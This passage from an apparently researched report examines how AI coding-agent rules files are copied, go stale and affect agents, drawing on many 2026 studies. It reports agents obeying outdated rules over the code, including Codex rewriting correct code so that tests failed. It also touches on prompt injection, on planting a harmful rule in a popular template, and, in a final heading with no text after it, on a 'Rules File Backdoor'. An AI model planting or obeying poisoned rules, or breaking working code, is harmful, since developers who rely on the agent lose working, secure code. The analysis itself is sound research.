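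It is impossible to say how much of the spread is due to Karpathy's name, because nobody has published the same rules under an unknown name for comparison. The file may also have spread because it is short, free and suited to any project, and because it was on the trending page for a time. The name doesn't guarantee success for every copy. A second Claude Marketplaces page titled *Karpathy Guidelines* covers the same text in another collection, where the skill is called "andrej-karpathy". That skill had 193 installs in early June, although the collection had 39,400 stars. Most people who wanted the rules had presumably found the original first.

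### Do most newer templates share its outline?

MCP Directory claims that most CLAUDE.md templates on GitHub now have the same structure: four to six numbered principles, short rules under each, and a closing section on how to tell whether the rules are working. It gives no count and doesn't say which templates it looked at.

The published counts don't support the claim, at least for the files that projects use. In Zarzycki's census, only 3.4% of instruction sets share a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, and 1.0% are near-duplicates of another owner's file. The opening line that Claude Code's set-up command writes is much more common, appearing in 11.5% of sets. The section headings that Cardoen and colleagues found most often, such as "project overview", don't come from Chang either.

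None of this answers the question for templates, which are a different group of files from the ones in finished projects. An author can also borrow an outline without copying a sentence. So far, the claim is one commentator's impression. A proper test would count how many templates published before and after January 2026 have the numbered principles and the closing section.

### Does the file work?

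At the end of the file, Chang lists signs of success, such as questions that come before coding rather than after a mistake, and fewer unnecessary changes. The repository contains no measurements of these signs. Its popularity can't replace measurements, because people can star a repository without trying it.

*Karpathy skills on OpenClaw* (Zhenylenko, 2026) is the one before-and-after test with a described method. Zhenylenko gave three coding agents the same tasks, drawn from 40 medium-sized pull requests in the software project OpenClaw. Each agent did six runs with the project's existing AGENTS.md of about 18,000 characters, and six with about 2,500 characters of "Karpathy-style" rules added at the top. A language model graded the code on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows the change after the rules were added.

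| | Auggie | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −3% | −7% | −7% |
| Tool calls (file reads, searches, commands) | −3% | −8% | −6% |
| Cost | −3% | −10% | −8% |
| Quality score | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The agents did less work for about the same result, except that Claude Code, the tool Chang wrote the file for, produced worse code. It touched about 5% fewer files per task and scored lower on both correctness and completeness. Zhenylenko suggests that Claude Code's system prompt may already be restrictive, so that further restrictions keep it from exploring enough. As Chang intended, all three agents wrote less unrequested documentation. Zhenylenko found no statistically significant difference in a second repository, whose instructions already overlapped heavily with the rules.

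Zhenylenko works for Augment Code, which makes Auggie, although the results hardly make the product look good. A more serious limitation is that the main results come from 40 hand-picked tasks in one project. The test also didn't compare the rules with 2,500 characters of other sensible advice, so the savings may not be due to these particular rules. And if the agents ran without a person to answer them, as is usual in such tests, the instruction to ask questions had little chance to help.

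The skills registry Tessl reports a more favourable result in *andrej-karpathy-skills*, where agents with the skill were 1.14 times as successful as agents without it. That figure is an average over three scenarios, which Tessl doesn't describe, and a single lucky result could produce it. Zhenylenko's test is better evidence, though it covers only one project. There, rules like these made agents somewhat cheaper to run but didn't improve their code.

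## Two studies of how much is copied and what becomes of the copies

Stars and install counts measure interest in a template, but not what people keep in their projects. Finding that out requires comparing rules files from many projects. Jiang and Nam (2026) did this for Cursor's .mdc rules in *Beyond the Prompt*, and counted the lines that several projects had in common. Sun and colleagues, at Leiden University, collected a much larger set of the older .cursorrules files. They didn't compare the texts, but they followed each file's history, which gives some idea of what happens to rules after somebody adds them to a project.

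### Counting duplicated lines

Jiang and Nam, of the University of California, Irvine, used a search service that covers public GitHub repositories with at least one star. It returned 487 repositories that had .mdc files and were neither forks nor archived. The researchers removed 86 of them: 43 whose rules were not in English, 15 that turned out to contain no .mdc files, 12 with only empty files or exact duplicates, 11 that used the .mdc extension for something else, and five that only published templates or examples. The remaining 401 repositories had 1,876 rules files.

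Many of these are large, established projects. The repositories averaged 7,064 stars and about 5,500 commits, although a few very large projects raise those averages. Organisations owned 73% of the repositories.

The researchers mainly wanted to sort the contents of rules files into categories. They removed code blocks, whose purpose they considered self-explanatory, and worked through the remaining text line by line. To study copying, they counted duplicated lines, meaning lines that appear word for word in another project's rules. For example, "Cache expensive operations" counts if two projects both have it, but not if one of them has "Cache costly operations" instead.

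They found 19,917 duplicated lines, or 28.70% of the total, which implies a total of about 69,400 lines. The mean was 49.67 duplicated lines per repository, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 164.20. A repository can't have fewer than zero duplicated lines, so a standard deviation more than three times the mean suggests that a few repositories had hundreds and most had far fewer than 50.

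### Why 28.70% and 16.30% are both right

Jiang and Nam also give a much lower figure. In repositories that were not complete duplicates of others, the average duplication rate was 16.30%.

The higher figure is the rate for the pooled lines of all 401 projects, so a project with 1,000 lines counts twenty times as much as one with 50. For the lower figure, the researchers calculated a rate for each project and averaged them, which gives every project the same weight. They also left out the complete duplicates, each of which would have added a rate of 100%.

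In an invented example, one project has 1,000 lines, 500 of them duplicated, and nine projects have 50 lines each, five of them duplicated. Across all ten projects, 545 of 1,450 lines are duplicated, or 38%. The average of the ten projects' duplication rates is only 14%, because nine of the projects have a rate of 10%.

The 16.30% average therefore better represents an ordinary project, where about one line in six also appears elsewhere. But in the ten projects with the highest rates, more than 96% of the lines matched, so their developers had added almost nothing of their own.

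### What people copy, and from where

The highest share of duplicates was among instructions about the model's own behaviour, such as to ask questions when a request is unclear or to act as an expert in some technology. Descriptions of the project were mostly unique. Jiang and Nam suggest that behaviour rules fit many projects without changes, and that developers may copy them because they have little experience writing such instructions.

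However, behaviour rules make up only 8% of all lines. Even if every one were a duplicate, they would account for fewer than a third of the 19,917 duplicated lines. Most of the duplicates must be about something else, such as coding style, testing or project structure.

The researchers traced some duplicated lines by hand and found several kinds of source. Papermark, a document-sharing program, had copied the line "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from Trigger.dev, a service it uses for background jobs. Other projects had copied general advice from projects with a similar set-up, and some had used community collections such as awesome-cursorrules. A few files seemed to have been written by a model, because the developer had left in a conversational opening such as "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern".

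Duplication isn't always a bad sign, as the Papermark case shows. Trigger.dev knows best how to import its own library, and all its users should follow the same instruction. By contrast, if two unrelated projects share a page of general advice, both developers probably found the same template. Jiang and Nam are more worried about waste. They think much of the copied text repeats documentation that the agent may already have access to, and takes up context that could hold information about the project.

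One of their findings, about C# projects, describes a single repository and can't be generalized to C# developers. C# projects had the highest average number of duplicated lines about the project itself, 61.14, and the researchers suggest that developers of desktop and business software copy rules from similar projects. The sample has only seven C# repositories, and the reported standard deviation, 161.77, is exactly what results if one repository had 428 such lines and the other six had none (428/7 is 61.14, and 428/√7 is 161.77).

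### What the count misses and what it overstates

Several of the study's decisions lower the figure of 28.70%. The study excluded forks, which often contain an exact copy of somebody else's rules, and repositories that only publish templates. It also counted only exact matches, which miss any line that a developer has reworded or translated, and it ignored copied code examples.

The researchers compared the 401 projects only with each other, so they could miss some copying. If only one project used a particular template from awesome-cursorrules, none of the template's lines would have a match in the sample, even if the developer had copied them exactly. For this reason alone, there would probably be more duplicates in a larger sample.

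Other things raise the figure. Short stock phrases such as "Write unit tests" can match by chance, and the paper mentions no minimum length for a line. Two repositories with the same owner may share rules because the same people wrote both. Rules written by a model can also match without copying.

It is hard to say which errors are larger. Chance matches are a serious problem for single lines, but they can't explain the projects where more than 96% of the text matched. The 28.7% covers every exact match, whatever its origin, so the paper's discussion goes too far in treating it as the share of lines that developers adopted from existing templates.

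### Near-duplicates in newer files

Zarzycki's census of CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files in popular projects avoids some of these problems. A paragraph counts as shared only if it has at least 80 characters and appears word for word in the files of at least three owners. Licence text and the standard lines that set-up commands write don't count. These criteria exclude most chance matches and all copying between two projects of the same owner. By this measure, 205 of 5,998 instruction sets (the 3.4% mentioned earlier) contain shared text.

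The gap between 3.4% and 28.70% is even wider than it looks, because the census counts a whole project if it contains a single shared paragraph, whereas Jiang and Nam counted individual lines. The census's stricter definition must account for part of the difference. Habits may have changed too, since many developers now start with a set-up command. Zarzycki found signs of one in 15.8% of instruction sets. The census also covers a later period, when people could install popular rules as plugins and leave no text in the project.

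The 1.0% figure for whole files can easily miss templates that developers copied and then adapted, as they are usually advised to do. Zarzycki cut each text into short pieces and divided the number of pieces that two files shared by the number found in either. Files with a score of at least 0.8 counted as near-duplicates. If a developer copies a template of 100 pieces and adds 30 about the project, the score is 100/130, or 0.77, so the file doesn't count, although it contains the complete template.

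Some text is identical because a framework or tool wrote it into the file, without anyone copying it. This happened in 93 instruction sets. In 44 of them, the Next.js development server had added a block warning the model that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training.

Duplicates are far more common among published skills. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) retrieved the instruction files of 155,547 skills from the registry SkillsMP and compared the 137,470 that remained after they removed those with almost no content. Keeping only one copy of each identical file would remove 20,016 of these entries, or 14.6%.

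They also built a program to find modified copies. It compares two skills' headers, prose and code separately, as well as the text as a whole, and combines the results into a probability that the skills are related. With a cutoff of 0.80, 66.8% of the skills matched at least one other, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. In one typical pair, somebody had taken a spreadsheet skill of about 10,600 characters and added 2,700 more without changing the rest.

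The 66.8% is less certain than the 14.6%. In the researchers' tests, about 98% of the pairs that the program flagged at this cutoff were genuine. But the main test set had 150 related and 150 unrelated pairs, while the program scored about five billion pairs in the full collection, nearly all of them unrelated. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in 10,000, about 500,000 of the 1.06 million matches it reported would be false. A test with 150 unrelated pairs can't rule out an error rate that low. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the program may be less precise in such a collection. They also note that similarity doesn't prove that one author copied from another.

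Part of the duplication comes from accounts that collect and republish other people's skills. Without the ten accounts that published the most, the share of skills with a match falls to 56.1%. A registry also isn't a sample of projects, so a skill can have thirty copies there and no users.

*Agent Skills* (2026), another analysis of published skills, reports that 46.3% of listings share a name with at least one other, ignoring capitalization and special characters. It calls these listings duplicates, but two people can easily give different skills the same name, such as "code-review".

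### A measure of homogeneity

Two groups of projects can have the same duplication rate but differ in how alike their projects are. If 30 of 100 projects have rules that also appear elsewhere, all 30 may use the same template, or they may form 15 unrelated pairs. A mistake in the shared rules would affect 30 projects in the first case and two in the second.

Homogeneity is the degree to which unrelated projects give their agents the same instructions. One way to measure it is the effective number of rule sets, 1/Σp², where p is the share of projects that use a given rule set and the sum covers all rule sets. The sum is the probability that two projects drawn at random, with replacement, use the same rule set. The effective number is the number of equally popular rule sets that would give the same probability, so a low number means high homogeneity.

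In an invented group of 100 projects, 40 use template A, 20 use template B and 40 each have their own rules. The squares of the shares are 0.4² = 0.16 for A, 0.2² = 0.04 for B and 40 × 0.01² = 0.004 for the rest combined. They add up to 0.204, and 1/0.204 is about 4.9. The group has 42 different rule sets, but it is as homogeneous as a group with about five equally common ones.

The table compares this group with the two possibilities above, which are also invented.

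| 100 projects | Σp² | Effective number of rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 use A, 20 use B, 40 have their own | 0.204 | 4.9 |
| 30 use one template, 70 have their own | 0.097 | 10.3 |
| 15 pairs share rules, 70 have their own | 0.013 | 76.9 |

None of the studies reports how many projects use each rule set, so nobody can calculate the true effective number from them. But Zarzycki's figures set a lower limit. If all 60 near-duplicates in the census were copies of one file and every other project had its own, the effective number would still be about 3,770 for 5,998 projects. Even if all 205 instruction sets with a shared paragraph counted as a single rule set, it would be about 750. The main rules files of popular projects are therefore very varied, at least in their wording. Agents may receive more uniform instructions than this suggests, because the census doesn't cover personal rules or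 plugins.

The effective number of rule sets depends heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as the same. If each of the 40 users of template A added a few lines, and every changed file counted as a separate rule set, the effective number would rise from 4.9 to 20.8, though the agents would read almost the same text as before.

A loose definition causes the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues put two skills in the same group if a chain of matches connected them, even if the two had little in common. They describe the resulting 56,043 groups as an estimate of how many distinct skills the registry contains. But the largest group contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, and these can't all be versions of one skill. Counting each group as one skill would give the whole registry an effective number of about five, which is far too low.

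A useful measurement would need a criterion between these extremes. For example, it could count two projects as users of the same template if most of the template's lines appear in both, whatever else the files contain.

### What happens to a rules file afterwards

The 12,110 files in the Leiden collection come from 11,427 repositories. Sun and colleagues searched GitHub in April and October 2025 and merged the results. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, so they used extra keywords to split the search into smaller ones, but they may still have missed some files.

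Most of the files (the 67.3% mentioned earlier) never changed after they were created. Another 16.1% changed once, and only 5.1% changed more than four times. Half of the changes affected fewer than ten lines. A single contributor handled 95.8% of the files, although only 68.5% of the repositories had a single contributor, so even when several people worked on the code, usually only one of them worked on the rules.

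Some files were unchanged because they were new when the researchers collected them or because the project had ended. In 54.2% of cases, the repository's last recorded change came within 30 days of the last change to its rules. In 43.3%, the code was still changing more than 30 days after the rules last changed, which is how rules become outdated.

Popular projects may revise their rules more often. According to Zarzycki, 81.8% of the instruction sets in the 2026 census changed after their creation. The difference is plausible because most of the Leiden repositories are small, and their developers may have had no reason to revise the rules.

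Developers added 40.7% of the 9,481 files with the necessary data within 24 hours of creating the repository. Of the files added in the first three hours, 63.4% were added within 20 minutes. The researchers also examined 3,171 commits that added a .cursorrules file. Of these, 60.7% added or changed more than ten files, and only 14.9% contained the rules file alone.

Someone who pastes a template from a website into an existing project would normally save one or two files. A commit with more than ten files on the first day looks more like a starter kit, which creates the code and the rules together. But it could also be a developer's first upload to GitHub after a month of work at home, with rules the developer wrote or pasted in during that month. Sun and colleagues didn't measure copying, so their figures can't separate these cases. Comparing the rules' text could, because projects made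 with the same starter kit should contain the same file.

One quotation in their paper does point to copying. They chose 65 rules files at random to read closely, and they use one .cursorrules file to illustrate contradictory instructions. One rule requires component names to be in camelCase and gives AuthWizard as the example. A later rule requires PascalCase, with the same example. A camelCase name begins with a small letter and a PascalCase name with a capital, so the example only fits the later rule. The arbitrary example "auth-wizard" also appears in Abrahamsson's Next.js template, so this file very probably descends from it. Somebody later changed or added a rule without noticing the conflict, so the agent has to choose between the two.

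### Outdated copies

A correction to a template doesn't reach copies that people have already pasted. The author has no list of those people, and the pasted text usually has no date or version number to show that it is out of date.

Papermark's line about Trigger.dev shows how this can go wrong. If Trigger.dev released a new version that programs had to import under another name, and corrected its own rules the same day, Papermark's copy would still prescribe v3. Jiang and Nam quote another rule about the same import that ends with "If not, STOP and FIX." An agent that obeyed it after an upgrade would change correct new code back to the old import.

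Automatic correction wouldn't be right for every project either. If Papermark hadn't upgraded yet, the old line would still be correct. The right advice about a particular library depends on which version of it the project uses, so Zuplo's method of keeping the instructions inside the installed package works better for such advice. It doesn't help with general templates, which don't belong to any package.

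Rules can become outdated even when the people who wrote them also maintain the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from the database company Supabase. After the company moved its dashboard to React 19, a skill file in the same repository still described it as a React 18 project and told agents to skip the new version's patterns. The maintainers corrected the file after 13 days. If another project had copied it during that time, its copy would still contain the old advice.

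Xu and Wu cite earlier research to show how common the problem is. In 441 company repositories, 73.8% of the AI configuration files never changed after they were created. In 23.0% of 356 public repositories, an automatic checker found instruction files that seemed to refer to code that no longer existed. Neither figure is specific to copied rules.

Instruction files can keep outdated lines through repeated edits. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three lines from real projects that were correct until the code changed. People later edited the three files two, four and 13 times, but left the outdated lines in place.

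The effect of an outdated line depends on whether anything fails when the agent follows it. One of the three lines gave the command for running certain tests in the program pyflow, but the tests had since moved to another folder. Mehtiyev and colleagues asked agents to repair bugs with the line outdated, corrected or removed. They did 732 runs in total, with 22 tasks across the three projects and two models. With the outdated test command, agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs, found no tests there and looked for the right place. They repaired the bug in nearly every run, so the finished code would not have shown the problem. But in 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests. Sonnet also needed about two extra tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct line. No agent in any of the three projects corrected the instruction file,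 so the next session would begin with the same mistake.

A wrong convention produces no such error. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file specified one convention, such as "print" for messages, and the existing code used another, such as "logging". Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file rather than the surrounding code in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

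Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two texts reach the model. The tool presents the rules file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as the result of opening a file. Developers train models to give instructions priority over such results, partly to protect against prompt injection, and outdated rules get the same priority.

Copied templates probably resemble these Python projects more than they resemble the pyflow case. People copy project-specific lines, such as folder names, least. General conventions are easy to reuse in other projects, and an agent can follow an outdated one for months without an error message.

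Xu and Wu used one sentence in the user's personal rules to instruct the agents to follow the existing code whenever documentation and code disagree, and to report every conflict. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and a developer can use those reports to correct the file.

The sentence relies on the existing code being right. If a team had just written a new rule to replace an old habit, its agents would keep the habit. The sentence also can't help much in a new project. Many of the Leiden files were added on the first day, when there may be little or no code to contradict them. If a template is already out of date, the agent writes the first modules in the outdated style, and the code then matches the outdated rules.

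## Tests of whether shared rules help, and the effects of using the same ones

Outdated rules can mislead a coding agent, and even correct ones may make no difference. In 2026, several researchers tested whether rules help by comparing how many of the same tasks agents solved with and without a rules file. Most used files written for the specific project, so their results apply only indirectly to copied templates. One large test used rules from public sources, including awesome-cursorrules.

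### Tests with a project's own rules file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, compared coding agents given no rules file, one written by a model, or one written by the project's developers. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real problem report from a GitHub project and checks the repair with tests the agent can't see. None of those projects had a developer-written rules file, so the researchers built a second benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did. Each agent tried each task once. The table gives the second benchmark's results, with averages calculated from the published figures.

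| | No file | Written by a model | Written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average success | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

Neither developer-written nor model-written files had a statistically significant effect on success compared with no file, although the developer-written files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Both made the work more expensive. On the SWE-bench tasks, model-written files lowered average success by about half a percentage point and raised the cost by 20%.

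The agents acted on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times if it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of the project's folders didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average, so these files probably repeat a lot of what is in the other documentation.

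The differences in this study's table are too small and too mixed to show that rules files tend to reduce success. People sometimes cite the study for that claim anyway, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) does.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without the project's AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Khatri calculates that a test of this size would miss even a 30-point effect almost half the time, so this is weak evidence that the files do nothing.

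Khatri also read the attempts that nearly succeeded. The agents had usually understood the project but made an engineering mistake that more information about the project would not have prevented.

In one of the three projects, the compiler opshin, the rules file did seem to save time. The file includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished 23% sooner. Only five tasks came from this project, so the saving could be chance, but the warning is a plausible cause. A public template couldn't include that warning, because its author doesn't know how long another project's tests take.

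### A test with rules gathered from GitHub

For *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 486 CLAUDE.md files from GitHub and 193 .cursorrules files from awesome-cursorrules. Nearly two thirds of the rules were specific to one project. The experiments focused on the rest, which other projects could plausibly reuse.

The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench tasks. To find tasks on which rules might matter, they ran all 500 tasks three times without rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice. They then ran each of these once under each of eight conditions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

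| Rules given to the agent | Tasks solved, of 58 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0% |
| Three public files chosen at random | 37 | 63.8% |
| Good practices chosen by the researchers | 37 | 63.8% |
| Public rules with the most stars | 35 | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong field, such as React rules for Python tasks | 34 | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right field | 33 | 56.9% |
| The most-starred rules with their sentences shuffled | 33 | 56.9% |
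| Only files that were already in CLAUDE.md format | 33 | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules help but that their content hardly matters. They suggest that having any instructions at all makes the model work more carefully.

The evidence for any improvement is weaker than the table suggests, because all seven sets of rules are compared with a single run without rules, which had a success rate of 50.0%. In their next experiment, the researchers ran the same 58 tasks three times without rules, and the average success rate was 60.3%. That equals the rate for the most-starred rules and is higher than the rates for four of the other six sets. The 50.0% run may just have been unlucky, which would make all seven sets look good. In a later experiment with 35 tasks, the agent did slightly worse with 18 hand-picked rules (65.7%) than in several runs with none (68.6% to 74.3%).

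The safer conclusion is that generic rules made little difference to whether Claude Code could repair a bug. This result bears most directly on copied templates. People who choose the most popular rules for their framework can't count on doing better than with three files picked at random, at least when repairing bugs.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the 18 rules one at a time. "Do not refactor unrelated code", which is close to the "surgical changes" principle in Chang's CLAUDE.md, appeared to be the most useful, since success fell by 20 points without it. All three rules that seemed to help were prohibitions, and all four that seemed to hurt were positive instructions, such as following the code style. With 35 tasks and 18 rules, some of these differences could be luck, and the researchers acknowledge that even the 20-point result would not be statistically significant after a strict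 correction for the number of comparisons. SWE-bench also rewards small repairs, which favours a rule against refactoring.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models seem to follow positive instructions more easily than prohibitions. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can follow an instruction perfectly and still waste effort.

The wording of rules may sometimes matter. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared human-written rules with rules that a program had repeatedly revised. On one benchmark, GPT-5 mini passed 46% of the tasks with the revised rules and 31% with the human-written ones. On an easier benchmark, the pass rates were about the same, but the revised rules cut the average length of the code from 21.7 lines to 12.7. A pass rate does not measure this improvement, or most of what style rules are for,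 such as making code look like the rest of the project.

### What developers want and what their files contain

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, compared the rules developers consider important with the ones they write. They collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with Cursor, Kiro or one of three similar editors, and surveyed developers who had edited rules files. The 99 developers whose answers they used gave high importance to architectural constraints (rules about a program's structure and the technologies it uses), but most of the rules in the projects were low-level instructions about workflow and code formatting.

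Developers may not be neglecting what they care about, because the number of rules on a subject is a poor measure of its importance. An architectural decision may take one line and a formatting convention twenty. The survey also reached different people from those who worked on the 83 projects. Of its 99 respondents, 39 described themselves as software architects, while about half of the projects had a single contributor and 60% had fewer than 50 commits.

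Templates may also be part of the explanation. A template's author can write formatting rules for every Next.js project but can't know how a stranger's program is structured. If developers start from a template and add little, they'll end up with files like these.

About 78% of the respondents said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors. Cai and colleagues also checked 160 new or changed rules against the commits just before and just after each change, and found that average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Some developers may have changed the code and the rule together, so the agent following the rules more closely may not explain the whole increase. A rule that corrects an error in one's own project has a more obvious use than a copied rule, which corrects an error that somebody else had, perhaps with a different model.

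### How a sensible rule can be useless or harmful

A rule is useless if the agent already has the same instruction. Nate_Fabian (2026) described such a case on Cursor's forum in *Agent prompt injects legacy user_rules block even when User Rules are empty*. The user had cleared the personal rules in Cursor's settings and kept them as files instead, but agents still received seven rules that the settings didn't show. Six of them duplicated the user's files, adding about 2,000 tokens per turn.

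Nate_Fabian took this for a bug. According to the reply, the seven rules were built-in instructions for Composer, Cursor's own family of models, and the text in the user's files had perhaps been copied from them. The copying was a guess, but the overlap is clear. The reply's advice to delete the duplicate files makes sense for somebody who only uses Composer. Other models have different built-in instructions, so a line that is redundant with one may be needed with another. Someone who publishes a template can't know which model its users will choose.

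A model may also do what a rule asks without being told. In *Compact Constraint Encoding*, models complied more than 99% of the time with rules that matched how they usually write code, and less often with rules that went against it. High compliance can therefore mean that the rule was unnecessary. For this reason, *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well agents follow instructions, labels each of its 642 rules as matching, opposing or neutral to what agents do by default.

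Rules can become unnecessary as models improve. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past mistakes by agents in a personal repository, with and without the fixes added at the time. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old mistake didn't return even without the fix. Only one of the three replays clearly tested the removal of a written rule, and each condition had just three runs, so the evidence is limited. But anyone who copied a template in 2024 could easily have rules against mistakes that current models no longer make. A quick way to check is to remove a rule and repeat a few typical tasks.

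A rule that contradicts the project can do more harm. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others. The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Some probably described a structure the team hoped to reach. The rules came from projects' own files, written by people who could have inspected the code. A rule pasted from elsewhere seems likely to fit even less well.

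When a rule and the code disagree, it is hard to predict which the agent will follow. *ContextCov* (2026) describes agents that copy common patterns from nearby code instead of obeying the written guidance. In Xu and Wu's experiments, agents followed the rules file in about 90% of their choices. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that compliance in the *ContextCov* tests rose from 67.0% to 88.3% when the system turned rules into automatic checks.

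Every unnecessary rule also takes up context, but there is limited evidence that this harms the work. Zhang and colleagues found no decline in success with up to 50 rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which file length had no significant effect on how well agents followed instructions. These results don't support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, though 50 short rules would fit within that limit. Extra work seems to be a bigger problem than extra text. If a template tells the agent to run every test after every edit, the user pays for all those test runs, however short the instruction is.

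### Does it matter if many projects use the same rules?

If most generic rules change so little, it may seem harmless for thousands of projects to share them. The argument against homogeneity is about the few rules that do change the code:

1. Many unrelated projects give their agents the same instruction.
2. The agents follow it, so it affects the code.
3. If the instruction is wrong or outdated, the same fault appears in all these projects.
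4. Faults that occur together are worse than the same number of unrelated ones.

Evidence that projects share instructions varies with the sample. Jiang and Nam found that 28.70% of the lines in the Cursor rules they studied also appeared in another project, but near-identical files were rare in Zarzycki's census of popular projects. There is stronger evidence that agents tend to follow specific instructions, including their use of uv in the ETH Zurich tests.

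The claim that a faulty shared rule will cause the same fault in many projects is mostly an inference. Xu and Wu's experiments come closest to testing it, but each of their artificial test projects had its own rules file. To show the effect in practice, researchers would have to find a faulty line in a popular template and check the code of the projects that copied it.

Projects can also have the same faults without sharing any rules, because many developers use the same few models. If a model tends to write unsafe database queries, it will do so in unrelated programs. A shared rule adds to this problem only if it causes a mistake the model wouldn't otherwise have made. A shared rule that requires safe queries could even reduce the problem.

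An invented example shows why the last premise matters. Each of 100 developers needs a rule about passwords, and any newly written rule has a 5% chance of being faulty. If they all write their own, about five projects will have a faulty rule, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. If they all copy the same rule, there is a 95% chance that no project has the fault and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average is five faulty projects either way, but copying makes a fault less likely to occur and more widespread when it does.

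Whether that trade-off is bad depends on the fault. If the fault makes 100 hobby programs a little slower, it hardly matters whether they all slow down at once or a few at a time. A shared security hole is more serious, because an attacker who learns to exploit it in one program can use the same method on the other 99. Someone who deliberately put a harmful rule into a popular template could also affect many programs this way.

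Defenders of shared rules can reply that common conventions make code easier to review. A developer who joins a project that follows them already knows how the tests are organised and what the names mean. Examining one template carefully also takes less time than examining 100 private files, and a useful rule that one person discovers becomes available to everyone. If somebody finds a mistake, the author can correct it at the source.

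So many people reuse shared rules that the convenience is obvious. The claims about review and correction are less certain. The early collections didn't require contributors to test a rule, and a correction doesn't reach people who pasted the old text. But pasted copies are easier to find, so a person who discovers a faulty rule can search GitHub for its exact words and warn the projects that have it. If 100 developers had made the same mistake in their own words, a text search would miss most of them.

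Widespread use of the same rules seems a minor concern for general advice, such as "write concise code", but a more serious one for precise technical instructions, such as which version of a library to import. A mistake in such an instruction changes the code directly, and a correct instruction can become wrong over time.

### Choosing rules files for a safety test

The tests above measured whether agents completed their tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues name security as a subject for further work. To test how safely agents behave under the rules people actually use, researchers must first decide which files to include, and copying complicates that choice.

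Researchers can weight each rules file by how many projects use it, which shows what happens in the common case. They can instead count each distinct rule set once, which gives a better idea of the range of instructions an agent may encounter.

Suppose a tester measures how often an agent deletes files unrelated to its task in the invented group of 100 projects described earlier. In that group, 40 projects use template A, 20 use template B and 40 have their own rules, which makes 42 rule sets in all. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented failure rates.

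| | Failure rate with A | With B | With each of the 40 other rule sets | Weighted by use | Each rule set counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is safer than most | 1% | 2% | 8% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| A is more dangerous than most | 10% | 2% | 2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |

In the top row, the weighted rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.0%. Counting each rule set once gives (1% + 2% + 40 × 8%)/42 = 7.7%, because template A then counts no more than a file one person wrote. In the bottom row, counting each rule set once leaves out most of the danger, because the worst template is also the most popular. Both figures are correct, but a tester who reported only one could make the same agent look about twice as safe or as dangerous.

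Removing duplicates also makes rare problems easier to find. If one of the 40 private files causes failures in half of all runs, a random sample of 20 projects has a 20% chance of including it, compared with 48% for a random sample of 20 of the 42 rule sets.

The right weight for a rule set is probably the number of agent sessions that load it, because a template in 40 abandoned projects matters less than one that 500 employees use every day. Toolmakers may have these figures, but outside researchers usually have to rely on public files, which leave out personal rules. Testers who remove duplicates need to be careful with modified copies. Two files may differ in only one line, but that line could be the most important one in the test if it tells the agent never to ask for confirmation.

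Zhang and colleagues removed duplicate rules and used at most 200 from any one repository, so their collection represents the variety of rules better than it represents common use. That suited their question about whether the content of rules matters. A company estimating how often its agent will cause damage next month would also need a rate weighted by how widely each rule is used, and separate results for the most common templates.

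## The Rules File Backdoor: a demonstration with invisible characters

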